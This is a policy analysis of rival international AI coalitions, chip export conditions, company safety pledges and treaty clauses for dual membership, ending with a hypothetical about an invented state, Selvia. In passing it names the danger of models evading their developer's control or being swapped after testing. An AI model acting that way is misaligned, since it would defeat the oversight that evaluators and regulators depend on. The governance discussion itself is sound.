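Chip licences could in principle carry safety conditions as well. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the United States should use continued access to win further commitments from Gulf states. These could include a duty to admit independent evaluators, but it might be poorly enforced, since CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* describes the agency that enforces export controls as understaffed and underfunded. Emirati officials also told CSIS that America's technological lead was the main reason they were willing to drop Chinese AI. China has since built LineShine, the world's fastest supercomputer,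 entirely with its own chips, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. If Chinese companies could sell such chips in large numbers, a host country would have less reason to accept American terms.

The UAE made its concessions while moving towards one camp, so they are not evidence that a dual member would do the same. Kazakhstan has kept a Chinese partner for one of its national models and still received American chips, but the conditions on its chip licences are not public.

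### Companies choose among regimes too

Developers choose among safety regimes more freely than states do. The European Commission's first list of signatories to its code of practice, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only some chapters and objected to the others, especially the one on copyright. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

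In September 2026, Meta and xAI signed the Joint Commitment, the White House accord, which has no penalties. This resembles forum shopping, but the two companies gained little because the AI Act still binds them in Europe. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accepted both sets of promises, and their second commitment is not known to have loosened the first.

Signing a pledge does not guarantee compliance, as an earlier round of pledges showed. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from fifteen AI companies, including to test models with simulated attacks and to protect model weights. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI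 highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so some companies may have kept their promise without saying how. They had a reason not to publish their security measures, since doing so can help an attacker. The pledge on weights also made little sense for signatories that mostly do not develop models. The study could not establish whether the pledges changed companies' conduct, since the companies might have done the same things anyway.

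Companies have since made further promises, at the Seoul summit in 2024 and in the Joint Commitment. All six signatories of the Joint Commitment except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledges. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the one-page Joint Commitment as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures, and quotes Trump's praise for "tremendous self-policing". It improves on the 2023 pledges by adding outside auditors. But Wang and colleagues had recommended commitments that the public could verify, and the Joint Commitment is not known to require companies to publish what the auditors find.

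### Which route matters most

At present, a host state can do the most damage through poor security for model weights. Copies of capable closed models already run abroad, and one theft could put a model beyond the reach of every rule its developer had accepted. Untested open models reach far more people, but the decisive step there is the developer's choice to publish the weights, which a host's memberships hardly affect.

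Where data centres are built could matter more within a few years, if the campus in Abu Dhabi and the one planned at Ekibastuz in Kazakhstan grow large enough to train frontier models. The host governments could then require tests from developers training there, or waive them to win business. A host with offers from both camps could more easily refuse either side's conditions. Accepting tests from either camp would become a serious risk only if WAICO adopted a weaker testing standard than the American one, because a dual member could then let developers choose between them.

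## Should a coalition forbid dual membership or set terms for it?

A coalition would probably serve frontier safety better by setting terms for dual members than by banning dual membership. A ban can work if the coalition controls something that a state cannot get elsewhere. That is largely true of American chips today but much less true of AI models, because anyone can download a capable Chinese one.

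### The case for making partners choose

The American argument is about trust. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who found it hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative "designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI".

Pax Silica's inner group has since given more grounds for that worry. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the ten signatories want to protect technologies, including software and know-how, whose theft could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage. Partners that share such technologies are all exposed if the least careful one lets them leak, so each has a reason to care who else the others work with. Jacob Helberg of the State Department also argued at a Hudson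 Institute event that America's opponents were turning supply chains into tools of coercion, with dependency "being used as a leash".

Membership in a rival regime is a poor guide to which countries will leak technology. The UAE is not in WAICO, yet CSIS doubted that the Emirati company G42 had fully broken with its Chinese partners. Kazakhstan could help WAICO with technical standards and open-source software without giving anyone access to American chips.

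The worry about dependence on foreign suppliers also applies to American ones. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance about their access to American frontier models, after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 this summer. A state that dropped its Chinese suppliers at Washington's request would depend more on American suppliers, just after the US government had shown it could cut customers off.

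It is also unclear what the state would get in return. Stanciuc mentions investment opportunities reserved for members, but Tanner and colleagues describe a July forum where several experts questioned what Pax Silica has to offer, since it has no public roadmap. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends it as the best-placed grouping of its kind but lists critics' complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent in its membership, which leaves out Canada and Mexico.

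### The case for leaving the door open

China objects to any forced choice. Three days after the draft letter became widely known, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that all countries may choose partners to suit their "national conditions and development needs", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). The most practical Chinese argument, made in Science and Technology Daily, is that excluding China will slow innovation and deprive American companies of markets and real-world uses for their products.

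Lin's principle does not settle the dispute, because it also lets the United States choose its partners and refuse chips to a state that joins WAICO. WAICO's Council could turn an applicant away for any reason, although Beijing presents the organization as open to all. Open membership also does not guarantee access to Chinese technology. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

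China also has a tactical reason to favour overlap. Its organisation was formed after Pax Silica and might have lost Kazakhstan if it had required members to leave the earlier group.

### What states in the middle want

Kazakh officials talk about investment and a share in writing the rules. They are not known to have argued publicly for dual membership itself, but academics have. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that Western policymakers mistake multi-alignment, the practice of working with several powers at once, for indecision. His example is ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which works with Washington on technical standards, with Beijing on its governance initiative and with Delhi on building skills, without adopting any one power's rules in full.

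Such states say they need suppliers and a voice on both sides, but only the voice requires membership. Tanner and colleagues report that several firms already mix American and Chinese models. Uzbekistan's digital minister reportedly discussed data centres with a senior American official in Tashkent five weeks before signing WAICO's agreement in July. Oybek Khodjaev, an AI governance researcher who relays that report from an Uzbek news site, thinks a founding seat gives such a state some representation, but no computing power and no independent way to check the models it uses.

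### Safety advocates on both sides

Some people who worry about advanced AI want a closed coalition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies secure their AI supply chain, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that support them. Supporters often add that a coalition with a secure lead can spend longer on testing.

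That argument depends on a lead long enough to use, and the best open Chinese models are only months behind. It also supports chip controls more than a ban on dual membership. A coalition could keep advanced chips out of China while its members attended meetings in Shanghai, if it could check where the chips were.

Others prefer agreements that anyone can join. The signatories named in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) include three safety groups: Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, Henry Papadatos's SaferAI and Nicolas Miailhe's AI Safety Connect. The Paris text is open to new endorsements, aims to make evaluation results accessible to countries in different regions, and is not known to restrict signatories' other memberships. Open membership makes sense for a danger such as loss of control over a model, since an accident could hurt people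 anywhere.

Another argument for allowing dual membership is that dual members keep a channel open between rivals. This argument is weaker, because the United States and China agreed in September to set up an incident channel without an intermediary.

### When a forced choice works

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred its members from trading those chemicals with outsiders. Staying out became expensive because most producers were in member states and no rival treaty offered easier terms. A fund set up in 1990 helped poorer members pay for substitutes, and by 2009 every UN member state had joined. The treaty exempted outsiders that could show they were meeting its limits, so the trade ban depended more on whether a state complied than on whether it had joined.

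By mid-2013 Armenia had finished negotiating a free trade agreement with the European Union. Russia wanted Armenia in its own customs union, and EU officials said Armenia could not join both arrangements, because members of a customs union no longer control their own tariffs. In September Armenia chose the customs union. It relied on Russia for defence and might have made the same choice anyway, but the EU lost the agreement and the reforms that came with it. In 2017 the EU and Armenia signed a looser agreement that was compatible with Armenia's membership of the Russian-led bloc.

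Kazakhstan's duties do not clash as Armenia's did, so a ban on dual membership would itself create the conflict. The outcome would depend on what each sponsor could withhold. China's offers at WAICO's launch included training and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to its Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). None of that replaces the Nvidia chips in Kazakhstan's supercomputers, so Washington could probably force a choice by threatening the chip licences. Threatening only to expel Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would be much weaker, like Washington's advice against joining the AIIB, which American allies ignored.

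Even a successful threat might not make models safer. If Kazakhstan left WAICO, its ministries could still download Kimi K3 and run it untested. If it left Pax Silica instead, Washington would lose some of its influence over how the country guards chips and weights. A forced choice can also make a state less willing to accept the burden of strict rules, as in the earlier numerical example.

### Terms that existing treaties already use

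A floor clause makes the stricter of two rules prevail. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste has a version that would suit an AI coalition. It bans waste shipments to and from non-members, except under separate agreements whose terms are "not less environmentally sound". The United States never ratified the convention but still trades waste with members under such agreements. An AI version might read: "A member may join any other agreement on frontier models, but shall apply whichever testing rule better protects public safety." The drafters would have to list the dangers the clause covers, because tests for different dangers, such as banned speech and help with cyberattacks, can't be ranked by strictness.

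A disconnection clause keeps EU law in force between EU members when they join a wider treaty. Article 27 of the Council of Europe's AI convention contains one, under which EU members apply EU rules to one another and the whole convention to the other parties. A bloc with strict rules can therefore join a weaker global treaty without diluting its own law, but the clause does not extend that law to states outside the bloc.

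Graded membership gives states different rights for different levels of commitment. Pax Silica is already moving toward this, with its affiliates and its inner group of ten, but it has not tied any grade to safety. A coalition could reserve its newest chips for members that test every frontier model on their territory, and a dual member could decide which grade to seek.

Conditions on access can also include inspection. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, a country that wants American nuclear technology must accept international inspections and may not pass the material on without American consent. If a country without nuclear weapons tests one, the United States can demand the return of American material and equipment. Kazakhstan has such an agreement, and in 2025 it chose Russia's Rosatom to lead construction of its first nuclear power plant since independence. The agreement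 lets Washington control what happens to American material while leaving Kazakhstan free to use Russian suppliers.

Mutual recognition spares companies from repeating the same test in every country. Since 1981, OECD members have accepted one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods. Non-members such as India, Brazil and South Africa have joined the scheme after teams from other countries examined how they supervise their laboratories. Each government still decides whether to allow a chemical, so a strict country can reject one that a lenient country approved on the same data.

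Turbov would go further and accept different rules that achieve the same outcome. He bases this on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, which converged on goals such as accountability and data protection. But agreement on goals in official documents is weak evidence that two tests for dangerous capabilities would flag the same models.

The last tool extends any concession to all members, as the most-favoured-nation clause in TRIPS does for patents. The 2009 nuclear agreement between the United States and the UAE includes a regional version. The UAE gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, and the United States promised it terms no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets an easier deal, the UAE can ask to reopen its own. Such a clause discourages governments from granting exceptions, but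 any exception they do grant spreads to others.

### A data centre in Selvia

Suppose an invented state, Selvia, belongs to two rival groups, the Coalition and the Organisation. The Coalition supplies it with advanced chips and wants an independent evaluator to test every frontier model before customers use it, checking whether it can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or evade its developer's control. The Organisation accepts a developer's own report that covers only cyberattacks.

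Selvia hosts a large data centre with three halls. Two contain Coalition chips, and the third contains chips from an Organisation member. A company from that country now wants to run a new model, Heron, in the third hall for customers in Selvia and abroad. It has only a report on cyberattacks. The table applies one tool at a time. The row on the disconnection clause assumes that both groups have also joined a global treaty that requires only the Organisation's report.

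| Tool | What Selvia must do | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity rule | Leave one group; test Heron only if it stays in the Coalition | Anyone can check membership; the tests need an inspector |
| Floor clause | Require independent tests for all three dangers, in every hall | Selvia's regulator, and other members if it must publish the results |
| Disconnection clause | Apply the Coalition's rules to Coalition companies, but accept Heron on its report | Selvia's regulator |
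| Graded membership | Meet the conditions of its grade, which at a low grade might cover only the security of Coalition chips | Coalition officials, at a periodic review |
| Access conditioned on inspection | Admit inspectors to the halls that the chip agreement covers | The inspectors |
| Mutual recognition | Accept the cyberattack results if the laboratory qualifies, and order tests for the other two dangers | Foreign teams that examine the laboratory |
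| Extension of concessions | Nothing new, but any waiver it obtains for Heron goes to every member | All members, since each could claim the waiver |

If the Coalition inspects only its own chips, Heron can run an untested model a few metres away in the third hall. The Coalition could borrow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule and supply chips for the first two halls only if the third is also inspected. Selvia would probably agree if the Coalition's chips earned much more than the others, but might refuse if the Organisation could replace them.

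Inspectors would need to confirm that the model in service is the one that passed the tests. They could compare a digital fingerprint of its weights file with one the evaluator had recorded. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so the comparison would reveal a swapped model. But customers often make legitimate adjustments to a model for their own work, and these would also change the fingerprint. The Coalition would have to decide which changes require a new test, or its inspectors would spend most of their time on harmless ones.

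A floor clause and full inspection would work best together for Selvia, because the clause sets a rule and inspectors check compliance with it. Recognizing the cyberattack test would reduce the company's costs without relaxing the clause or the inspections. An exclusivity rule would be easier to enforce, but if Selvia left the Coalition, Heron would run untested and the Coalition would have no right to inspect it.

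At present no one could do the inspectors' job. Khodjaev found no documented mandate for independent verification in either Pax Silica or WAICO. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does, however, have agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In July a Chinese state research academy launched an initiative in Geneva that calls on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities. The Paris signatories have promised a public repository of evaluation findings. Selvia's regulator could consult that repository without joining anything, but it would find results for Heron there only if someone had already tested the model.
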